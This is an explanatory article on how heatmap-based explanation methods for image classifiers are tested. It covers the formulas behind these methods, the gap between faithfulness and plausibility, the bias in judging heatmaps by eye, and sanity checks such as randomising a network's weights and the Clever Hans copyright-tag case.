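# Judging AI explanation methods by eye: benchmark problems, prior knowledge and the biases that follow

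## Explanation methods and the benchmark problems used to test them

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and one of its inputs and produces an account of why the model gave the output it did. People want such accounts because the models, mostly neural networks, consist of millions of learned numbers rather than readable rules. Researchers in image recognition proposed the methods described below between 2013 and 2017, and scientists in other fields, including climate science, soon adopted them. The usual way to test a method was to run it on a familiar problem and judge by eye whether the resulting picture showed what the model should have used. This judgment depends on the viewer's own idea of the right answer, so viewers can accept a wrong explanation or reject a correct one.

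### What an image classifier computes

A typical network receives a photograph of a cat as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Each number is an input feature. An image classifier is a function that turns these features into one score for each of its classes, including "cat".

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the convolutional network, the standard design of the period. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below and sets every negative response to zero, an operation called ReLU. Some layers then keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. The last layers combine the remaining responses into class scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that sum to one.

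The network learns its filters from labelled images. Training starts from uninformative weights, compares the network's probabilities with the correct label of each image, and adjusts every weight to reduce the error. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million labelled images, going through the full set 70 times, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. This procedure never specifies which part of a picture the network should use. The network can learn to predict the label "cat" from any pattern that goes together with cats in the training images, such as the ears, the texture of the fur or the sofa on which people tend to photograph their cats. The sofa would be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what people think the task is about.

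A network gives each class $c$ a score $S_c(x)$ on image $x$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Attributing the cat score to the input means giving each feature a number for how much it contributed to that score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add that a contribution only makes sense relative to a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of everything. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, usually unconsciously, with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition, the usual baseline is a black image.

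A heatmap, also called a saliency map, arranges the numbers in the shape of the photograph and shows them as colours. In the usual colour scheme, red marks features that raise the score and blue marks features that lower it (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*).

### The methods and their formulas

One of the earliest of these methods starts from a simple case. If the score were linear, $S_c(x) = w^\top x + b$, the size of each weight $w_i$ would show how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore proposed the **gradient**:

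$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly a network's score for a class, such as "cat", would react to a tiny change in each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs of the gradients and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative itself jumps about. They moved an image along a path so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart, and the derivatives at a single pixel changed considerably on the way. Their remedy, **SmoothGrad**, adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the maps:

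$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

This measures how the score reacts on average in a small neighbourhood of the image. The user chooses the number of copies and the strength $\sigma$ of the noise.

**Input times gradient** multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

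In a linear model, the product of gradient and input is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the score, and in a deep network it is an estimate of that. If the image format codes black as zero, the multiplication gives every black pixel a value of zero, however the network uses that pixel. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which such a map can never highlight.

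**Integrated gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, follows a straight line from the baseline to the image and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients measures how much each feature adds to the model's score as the whole image fades in from a black baseline. The contributions sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness.

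A function of one variable shows why it can help to average gradients along a path. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x$ can have caused the change. Yet the gradient at 2 is zero, so input times gradient is also zero. Integrated gradients multiplies the distance, 2, by the average slope along the path, one half, and returns 1. Something similar can happen with the cat if its ears have already raised a score to its maximum, because small changes to them then no longer affect the score.

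**Guided backpropagation** tampers with the backward pass. To compute a gradient, a program sends a signal $R$ from the output back to the pixels, and at each ReLU the signal passes only where the forward input $X$ was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also blocked the signal wherever the signal itself was negative:

$$R_l = R_{l+1}\cdot \mathbf{1}[X_l > 0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{l+1} > 0]$$

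Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The remaining signal follows the paths by which pixels excite the chosen output, since the method removes inhibiting paths at every layer. The maps are much sharper, but as Springenberg and colleagues note, they are no longer the gradient of the network's score.

**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small feature maps $A^k$, each recording where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. The method averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ positions of each map to obtain a weight, adds the maps up with those weights, and keeps the positive part:

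$$L_c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A Grad-CAM map shows roughly which regions of a photograph contain patterns that favour a given class. The map is coarse, and software enlarges it to the size of the photograph. Multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map produces a more detailed combined map, called Guided Grad-CAM.

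**Occlusion** needs no derivatives at all. One covers part of the image, runs the network again and records the fall in the score. In the version that Ancona and colleagues use for comparison, one feature at a time goes to zero:

$$R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_i = 0]})$$

Zeiler and Fergus instead slid a grey square across the picture. In one photograph, of a pomeranian with a ball, the network's top label was "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. This is the most direct of the measurements, since it records what the network does with an altered image. It is also slow, and the result depends on the size of the square. Ancona and colleagues got a map that concentrated on the main subject only when they used larger squares.

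### Sensitivity and attribution

Some of these formulas measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Others measure attribution, which is how much the feature contributed to the actual output. Both are called "importance" in everyday speech, but they can rank features in opposite orders.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and attribution with the function $Y = \sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ at the point where both variables are zero. The derivative with respect to $X_1$ is $\cos(0) = 1$ and the derivative with respect to $X_2$ is $-\sin(0) = 0$, so by sensitivity only $X_1$ matters. By attribution only $X_2$ matters, because the cosine term contributes all of the output, $Y = 0 + 1 = 1$. Sensitivity is measured in units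 of output per unit of input, while attribution is measured in units of output.

Ancona and colleagues make the same point with an investment example. Suppose a person's capital in ten years will be $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. To decide where to put the next dollar, the person should compare the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and the second for 10,000. Both the derivatives and these contributions are useful, but someone who used the contributions to decide where to put the next dollar would choose the worse investment.

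The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion estimate attribution, and Ancona and colleagues prove that these three agree exactly for a linear model with a zero baseline. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM fit neither group neatly. Guided backpropagation computes a modified form of sensitivity, while Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations and so resembles input times gradient applied near the top of the network. Readers can't tell from a heatmap alone which quantity it shows. A bright patch on the cat's ear may mean that the ear produced the score, or only that changing the ear slightly would change the score, and papers have used "saliency map" for both kinds of heatmap.

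### Benchmark problems have labels but no explanations

A benchmark problem is a standard dataset and task on which researchers compare methods. MNIST consists of small images of handwritten digits, white strokes on black, and the task is to name the digit. The version of ImageNet used for its annual competition has more than a million photographs in 1000 classes of everyday objects and animals. Fine-grained datasets cover a narrower range and are harder. In Caltech-UCSD Birds, for example, the task is to identify which of 200 species a bird belongs to, where the difference may be a wing bar or the colour of the beak. As an example familiar to climate scientists, *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) gives the classification of El Niño and La Niña years, the warm and cold phases of a natural cycle centred on the tropical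 Pacific.

These problems are appealing for testing explanations because people already know them well. A climatologist expects a heatmap for an El Niño year to highlight the tropical Pacific, a birdwatcher expects one for a bird to highlight its field marks, and anyone expects one for a cat photograph to highlight the cat. But each dataset contains a ground truth only for the classification, such as "cat" for a photograph or "El Niño" for a year. It has none for the attribution, which is how much each pixel or patch of ocean contributed to a particular network's output. Smilkov and colleagues gave this lack of ground truth as their reason for judging heatmaps qualitatively. Five years later, in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) said it was still very difficult to determine which method works best, for the same reason.

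Some image collections come with boxes that people have drawn around the objects, and a natural score is the share of the heatmap that falls inside the box. Adding boxes to more images would not fill the gap, because a box records only where the object is, and the network may have used its surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. That heatmap could be correct if the network had learned to associate butterflies with leaves, but a box around the insect can't show whether it had.

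Gevaert and colleagues draw the underlying distinction between how informative a feature is in the data and how much a given model relies on it. A model may use only some of the informative features, or it may rely on features that carry no real information because it has overfitted its training set. Expert knowledge is about the data, but an explanation method is supposed to describe the model. For example, sea temperatures in distant oceans often vary with those in the tropical Pacific, so a network could in principle sort the years correctly while relying on a region no climatologist would have named.

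Even when a model is fully known, there is not always one correct way to divide its output among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the variables go from 0 to $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients credits the whole increase to $x_1$, because the smaller variable determines the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, an older rule from economics that averages over the orders in which the variables could change, credits half to each. Occlusion would credit the full increase to each, since setting either variable to zero reduces the output to zero, and the contributions would then add up to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of the first two answers is "somewhat subjective". The methods disagree because the variables act jointly, as features in photographs nearly always do. An unambiguous ground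 truth requires a task in which the contributions can be separated, so Mamalakis and colleagues built synthetic data from a formula chosen for that property.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Without a correct explanation to compare against, a viewer can still say whether a heatmap looks right. Two different virtues hide in that phrase. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that nothing guarantees that a plausible explanation truthfully reflects the model's reasoning. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cite them alongside several others who warn against treating the two as one criterion. (Nauta and colleagues write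 "correctness" where this account has "faithfulness".)

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a cat on a sofa, and an explanation method returns a heatmap that highlights the cat's ears and nose. A viewer finds this satisfying because people recognise cats by those features. Mamalakis and colleagues use this example to point out that the viewer's satisfaction doesn't prove the network based its output on the ears and nose. It may have relied on the fur or the sofa. The viewer has compared the heatmap with a belief about cats, not with the network's computation. Knowing that the label was correct wouldn't help, because a network that relied on the sofa would also have labelled this photograph correctly.

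If the network did rely on the sofa, a faithful heatmap would highlight the sofa and not the cat, and many viewers would conclude that the explanation method had failed. A method that highlighted the ears of every cat, whatever the network had done, would look better to them. Such a method is plausible, because Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular methods produced much the same picture after random numbers replaced the network's weights.

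Plausibility is still useful, because an explanation that no one can follow is of little help to the doctor or engineer who asked for it. Nauta and colleagues include intelligibility in their definition of an explanation, which must present some aspect of a model's workings in terms a human can understand. But this requirement applies only to the explanation's form. A heatmap that highlights a sofa is as easy to read as one that highlights a cat's ears, and only knowledge of the network can show which accurately reflects how it works.

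## How judgement by eye works as a test, and what it cannot separate

Researchers who test an explanation method rarely have that knowledge of the network, and many have judged the method's heatmaps by eye instead. They pick a familiar problem and a network that solves it well, and decide which features they expect the network to use. Then they run the method on some inputs and accept it if the heatmaps match their expectation.

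A viewer's expectation usually comes from knowledge of the subject. For a network that detects pneumonia in medical images, *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a plausible heatmap as one that highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. Viewers do not have to write down their expectation beforehand, so they can also form it while looking at the heatmap.

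Rieger and Hansen (2019) give a typical example in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*. They proposed averaging the heatmaps of several methods, and also a variant that gives less weight to places where the methods disagree. On ImageNet photographs, SmoothGrad concentrated on one isolated feature, while the variant's map covered the whole object and gave extra weight to details such as an animal's face. Rieger and Hansen preferred the combined map because it agreed with the human intuition that classification uses context and doesn't rely only on, for example, a bird's beak.

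That comparison shows only that the result looked right to Rieger and Hansen, not whether the networks relied on the beak. An average of several maps also tends to be more spread out than the most concentrated of them, whatever the network does. For other evidence, Rieger and Hansen removed the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how fast the network's output fell. Their variant scored best on all five networks.

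Mamalakis and colleagues criticise this kind of test because it relies on visual inspection and the scientist's prior knowledge of the problem. People's perception of an explanation is subjective and often biased, a claim that later experiments on viewers' beliefs support. Mamalakis and colleagues add that, without a ground truth of attribution, researchers risk picking the samples and methods that suit them and reinforcing their own biases.

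### How common the practice is

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, the period when most of these methods appeared. They found that 33% of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study, and some had both. Only 23% of the user studies recruited experts in the relevant field.

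The share of papers that relied only on anecdotes fell over the period. But a quantitative evaluation can still depend on what the viewer expects. In 73 of the papers, the quantitative evaluation covered only one property of the explanations, often their agreement with prior knowledge.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for human studies in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. The titles or abstracts of 253 contained terms that suggested tests with people, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the total, did report such a test.

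The gap between 22% and 0.7% comes mostly from how the papers were counted. Nauta and colleagues read papers from selective conferences. Suh and colleagues searched by keyword, so their count would have missed any study that the abstract didn't describe in the right terms. Their total also includes papers that only apply a known method. They acknowledge that their search was imprecise, but calculate that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

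User studies remain uncommon in more recent papers at machine-learning conferences. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The model agreed with human readers on 22 of 25 sampled answers. It recorded what the papers claimed, without judging whether their tests were sound.

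Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. The most common check was comparing explanations with expert knowledge, which 44.1% of respondents did, while 23.5% said they hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, but reviews of medical imaging also suggest that people who apply explanation methods test them less than their inventors do.

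*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, most of which used Grad-CAM or a related method. In 56 of them (91.8%), the researchers checked, mostly by eye, whether the explanation pointed to a plausible part of the anatomy. None tested faithfulness. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a wider review of medical imaging, found that only 10 of 124 studies formally evaluated explanations with defined metrics. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* also describes many assessments that rely on plausibility.

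More user studies wouldn't necessarily help. Suh and colleagues found that many of the studies they read asked participants yes-or-no questions, such as whether they thought the method was explainable. Others had participants compare the new method with an obviously worse one, such as one whose explanations had grammatical errors. Such studies collect more people's impressions of the output, but the participants know no more about the network than its developers did.

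### One picture, two possible faults

What a heatmap shows depends both on what the network does and on how accurately the method reports it. The viewer sees only the combined result. Suppose, as before, that a network labels a photograph of a cat on a sofa correctly, and that the viewer expects it to have used the cat. Suppose also that an unfaithful method simply traces the main object in any photograph. There are then four cases:

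| The network relies on | The method is | The heatmap highlights | The viewer's verdict on the method | Is the verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the cat | faithful | the cat | accept | yes |
| the cat | unfaithful | the cat | accept | no |
| the sofa | faithful | the sofa | reject | no |
| the sofa | unfaithful | the cat | accept | no |

The viewer is right only when the network uses the expected features and the method is faithful. If the network relies on the cat but the method is unfaithful, the heatmap happens to be correct for this photograph, but the method would have produced the same heatmap for a network that relied on the sofa. If the network relies on the sofa and an unfaithful method highlights the cat anyway, the viewer ends up trusting both a bad method and a network with a shortcut. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same four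 combinations and also marks only one in which visual plausibility leads to a correct conclusion.

The table slightly understates how well viewers can spot unfaithful methods, because not all such methods trace objects. Some might scatter colour at random, and a viewer would rightly reject those. So judgement by eye can catch an unfaithful method only when its output also looks bad.

When a heatmap looks wrong, the error may be in the explanation method or in the network, and the viewer can't tell which by looking. Nauta and colleagues cite Gilpin and co-authors for this point. A viewer who blames the network may give up a model that works well.

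Knowing that the network is accurate does not help either. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) discusses the Rashomon effect, in which models that perform about equally well produce different explanations. Two networks that are equally accurate on cats could therefore belong in different rows of the table.

The rating study in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) shows how much the network alone can affect viewers' opinion of a heatmap. The study used the plain gradient as the explanation method throughout and varied how the network was trained. One version had ordinary training. A second had adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an algorithm has altered slightly to mislead it. A third combined adversarial training with a filter that smooths the network's internal feature maps.

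The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each saw 20 images, ten from a set of small photographs (CIFAR-10) and ten from a set of clothing pictures (FMNIST). For each image, they saw one heatmap from each version of the network, without knowing which version had produced it. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it led them to trust the model's classification.

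| Training of the network | Sufficiency | Trust | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Faithfulness score on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% | 0.23 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% | 0.24 |

The ratings are averages over both sets of images. Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, by removing the most highlighted pixels and recording how much the network's performance dropped. The faithfulness score rose slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the clothing pictures, from 0.22 to 0.23. The two scales aren't comparable, so we can't conclude from these figures that the ratings rose too much. But the participants' comments suggest what they were responding to. They called the ordinary network's heatmaps too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for highlighting important features and matching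 the object better.

All of these heatmaps were gradients of the networks they came from. The ordinary network's map was speckled because the network's score really did respond to scattered pixels. Participants rated that map lowest and put more trust in networks that made about twice as many errors on unaltered images. Those networks resist deliberate manipulation far better, which could justify the trust, but participants could not tell this from the heatmaps.

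Bhusal and colleagues wanted to know whether their training produced maps that people find more sufficient and trustworthy, and the ratings measure this. The ratings would be poor evidence about the gradient as an explanation method, since every condition used it.

### How much a good-looking heatmap is worth

A heatmap that looks right is evidence that the method is faithful only if faithful methods produce such heatmaps more often than unfaithful ones do. The following numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

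Suppose that half of all explanation methods are faithful and that networks use the expected features 80% of the time. A faithful method produces a heatmap that looks right only in those cases. An unfaithful method traces edges and produces one that looks right 90% of the time, whatever the network does. Out of 1,000 heatmaps, 500 come from faithful methods, and 400 of these look right. The other 500 come from unfaithful methods, and 450 of these look right. If $F$ means that the method is faithful and $R$ that the heatmap looks right, then

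$$P(F \mid R) = \frac{400}{400 + 450} \approx 0.47$$

Before looking at a heatmap, the viewer should give the method a 50% chance of being faithful. If the heatmap looks right, the viewer should lower this to 47%. If it looks wrong, the viewer should raise it to 67%, because 100 of the 150 heatmaps that look wrong come from faithful methods. In this case, a viewer who accepts heatmaps that look right and rejects the others does slightly worse than a coin toss.

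More examples don't fix this. Each good-looking heatmap multiplies the odds that the method is faithful by 0.8/0.9. If the examples were independent, ten good-looking heatmaps would lower the chance that it is faithful to about 24%. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, because a network that uses a shortcut for one cat probably uses it for others, but this only makes the additional pictures less informative.

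A good-looking heatmap supports the method only if networks use the expected features more often than unfaithful methods produce good-looking heatmaps. Better networks make little difference in this example. Even if they used the expected features 99% of the time, a good-looking heatmap would only raise the chance that the method is faithful from 50% to 52%. The kind of unfaithful method matters much more. If unfaithful methods mostly produced random speckle, and their heatmaps looked good only 10% of the time, a good-looking heatmap would raise the chance to 89%.

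Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, and they surely differ between fields. But the calculation shows that a researcher who treats a good-looking heatmap as evidence has to assume that wrong methods usually look wrong. That assumption fails for some popular methods, as Adebayo and co-authors showed by replacing a network's weights with random numbers.

### The answer has to come first

To pass or fail a heatmap by eye, the viewer must already have an idea of what the network should use, but people often want an explanation because they don't know this. Mamalakis and colleagues mention that geoscientists hope to gain physical insight from these methods by learning which inputs were useful to a successful network.

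Suppose a network predicts a region's rainfall from sea temperatures and relies on a patch of ocean that no one had connected with that region. A faithful heatmap would highlight the patch. A climatologist judging by eye would count that heatmap as a failure and might prefer a method that highlighted the more familiar tropical Pacific. The test penalises a method for revealing something new, and a researcher choosing among many methods this way would tend to pick one that reproduces existing beliefs.

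Rieger and Hansen's bird example raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Beak colour can distinguish two species, so a network could reasonably rely on the beak alone. If this network did, the concentrated map they liked less would have been the more accurate one.

User studies can have this bias too. Nauta and colleagues report that both Herman and Ancona and co-authors warn that people favour simpler explanations close to their expectations, which puts methods that reflect the network more faithfully at a disadvantage.

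A reasonable reply to the charge of circularity is that a familiar benchmark problem could test an explanation method the way melting ice tests a thermometer. People check the thermometer in ice, where they know the temperature, and then trust it in places where they don't. They could likewise check an explanation method on pictures of cats before trusting it on rainfall data.

The comparison with a thermometer would hold if the benchmark came with a known attribution. Melting ice has the same temperature whichever thermometer is used, but two networks can use different parts of the same cat photograph. The thermometer argument therefore supports building problems with a known attribution, as Mamalakis and colleagues did with their synthetic climate data.

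### What looking has found

Judgement by eye still has some uses, and it takes almost no effort. If a heatmap is blank, or looks like static for every input, a developer knows to check the code before running more demanding tests. Researchers call this face validity, and Nauta and colleagues describe it as a first test. It works best when failures are visible in the heatmap, as in the invented example where a good-looking heatmap raised the chance to 89%.

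Rieger and Hansen defend visual evaluation more narrowly. They admit that it can mislead, but say there is "no better way available" to check whether an explanation agrees with intuitive human understanding. This is fair as long as the conclusion is about plausibility.

A stronger argument is that people looking at heatmaps have discovered shortcuts that accuracy figures did not show. The best-known case is named after Clever Hans, a horse that became famous around 1900 for supposedly being able to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face.

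Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar trick in a classifier of horse photographs. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises hand-designed measurements of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear model. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images with 20 object classes. On horses, the two models had nearly the same average precision (a score that rewards ranking horse images above the rest), with 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

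Lapuschkin and colleagues produced heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes a model's score backwards through its layers until every pixel has a share. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector model's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a small copyright tag.

They then looked through the dataset and found such tags in about a fifth of the horse images. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers had collected the images automatically from Flickr, and that neither they nor the competition's participants had noticed the tags for many years. It adds that, in the extreme case, a heatmap can expose such behaviour from a single test image.

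A bright corner in a heatmap did not alone show that the model relied on the tag. A viewer following the procedure at the start of this section would have seen a horse classifier that seemed to ignore the horse, and would have judged that the explanation method had failed. Lapuschkin and colleagues instead used the surprising heatmap to form a hypothesis about the model, which they tested by editing the photographs.

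When researchers cut the copyright tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. The neural network's output barely changed, so damage to the image is unlikely to explain the Fisher vector model's failure. The researchers also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model correctly judged that the car was not a horse, but classified it as one when they added the copyright tag.

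These experiments don't depend on the heatmap being faithful. If layer-wise relevance propagation had highlighted the corner by mistake, removing the tag should have made little difference to the score, and adding it to the car should have done nothing. The search through the dataset explained how the model could have learned the shortcut.

The same classifier also seemed to recognise boats by the water beneath them. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane".

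Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) later made this sort of intervention a condition for accepting a heatmap. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, a study of a detector of AI-generated photographs, they warn that a heatmap can be smooth, reproducible and convincing yet have nothing to do with the model's response. They count a heatmap as an explanation only if deleting the regions it highlights changes the detector's score more than deleting regions chosen without using the detector.

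In the horse case, an odd heatmap led to an experiment, but people have less reason to run one when the heatmaps look right. Lapuschkin and colleagues noted that the neural network's heatmaps for aeroplanes generally concentrated on the body of the plane. They manually inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes and found nothing suspicious in the aeroplane ones.

Lapuschkin and colleagues later used a computer to group the heatmaps of each class by similarity, and the aeroplane images fell into several distinct clusters. In one cluster, the network was using the image borders. The network accepts only square inputs, so the software had filled out the photographs by repeating their edge pixels, which for aeroplanes mostly produced strips of plain blue sky. When they filled the borders differently, the network's output changed strongly.

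## Heatmaps that look right without depending on the model

An edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, is the extreme case of an unfaithful method with good-looking output. It uses no network and no training data, so its output can't explain any classifier's prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with heatmaps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to it. The edges in a photograph can also coincide with the parts that seem relevant to the label. A viewer who mistook the edge detector's output for an explanation might therefore accept it, and Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here.

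This resemblance doesn't prove that a method ignores the network, because a network may well rely on edges. To test whether methods do ignore the network, Adebayo and colleagues changed it and kept the photographs the same.

### Replacing what the network has learned

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If a heatmap stays the same when the weights change, it can't help anyone find errors in what the network learned. In a linear model, the gradient is the weights, so changing them always changes the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether explanations of deep networks also change with the weights.

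Cascading randomisation replaces the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers, then does the same to each layer below until the whole network is random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. Layer-by-layer randomisation replaces the weights of one layer at a time and leaves all the others as trained. Both versions were run on Inception v3 and on smaller networks for MNIST digits and for clothing pictures.

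In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it gave more than 95% of these images their shuffled label. The network could do this only by memorising, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that stays the same after someone shuffles the diagnoses does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

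They compared heatmaps by eye and with several similarity measures. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by attribution and compares the two rankings, giving 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They computed it once with signed attributions and once with absolute values, which treat evidence for a class the same as equally strong evidence against it. For ImageNet they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a correlation between the edge directions in the two maps. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and every score was within 0.002 of zero.

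| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, with more disconnected regions |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | changes somewhat, but still credits most of the digit |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | keeps the input's shape, but the signs change | keeps the input's shape, but the signs change |

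Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Guided backpropagation's failure is easiest to see in a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Replacing all of the network's weights with random numbers left its guided backpropagation map virtually indistinguishable from the original.

Input times gradient and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline stayed visible in both maps after several blocks of the network were randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the edge-direction measure also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A viewer judging by eye could have mistaken a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate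 explanation.

### Edges from an untrained filter

An untrained network can produce a recognisable picture partly because of its architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere, so it treats all uniform regions alike, whatever the filter's weights are. Adebayo and colleagues show what follows for a network with a single 3 by 3 filter $w$, whose output is the sum of all positive filter responses. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel is then

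$$\frac{\partial l(x)}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine nearby responses are positive. This pattern stays the same across a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the gradient does too.

A heatmap can mark an edge even when the model is untrained, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3. At each pixel, a filter with arbitrary weights adds 0.4 times the left neighbour and 0.2 times the right neighbour, and subtracts 0.5 times the pixel itself. Away from the ends of the row, its response is positive everywhere except at the fifth pixel, where it is $0.4 - 1.5 + 0.6 = -0.5$. Setting negative responses to zero and summing the rest gives a total whose gradient, again away from the ends, is 0.1 in the flat parts but −0.3, 0.6 and −0.1 at the fourth,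 fifth and sixth pixels, so the heatmap would mark the edge.

Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens when many layers are stacked. For the plain gradient, the effect disappears in larger random networks. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove that the gradient map is approximately noise when a network has many random filters and random output weights of both signs. This is consistent with the gradient passing the randomisation test. A method has to do more than take the gradient for the edges to survive in a deep network.

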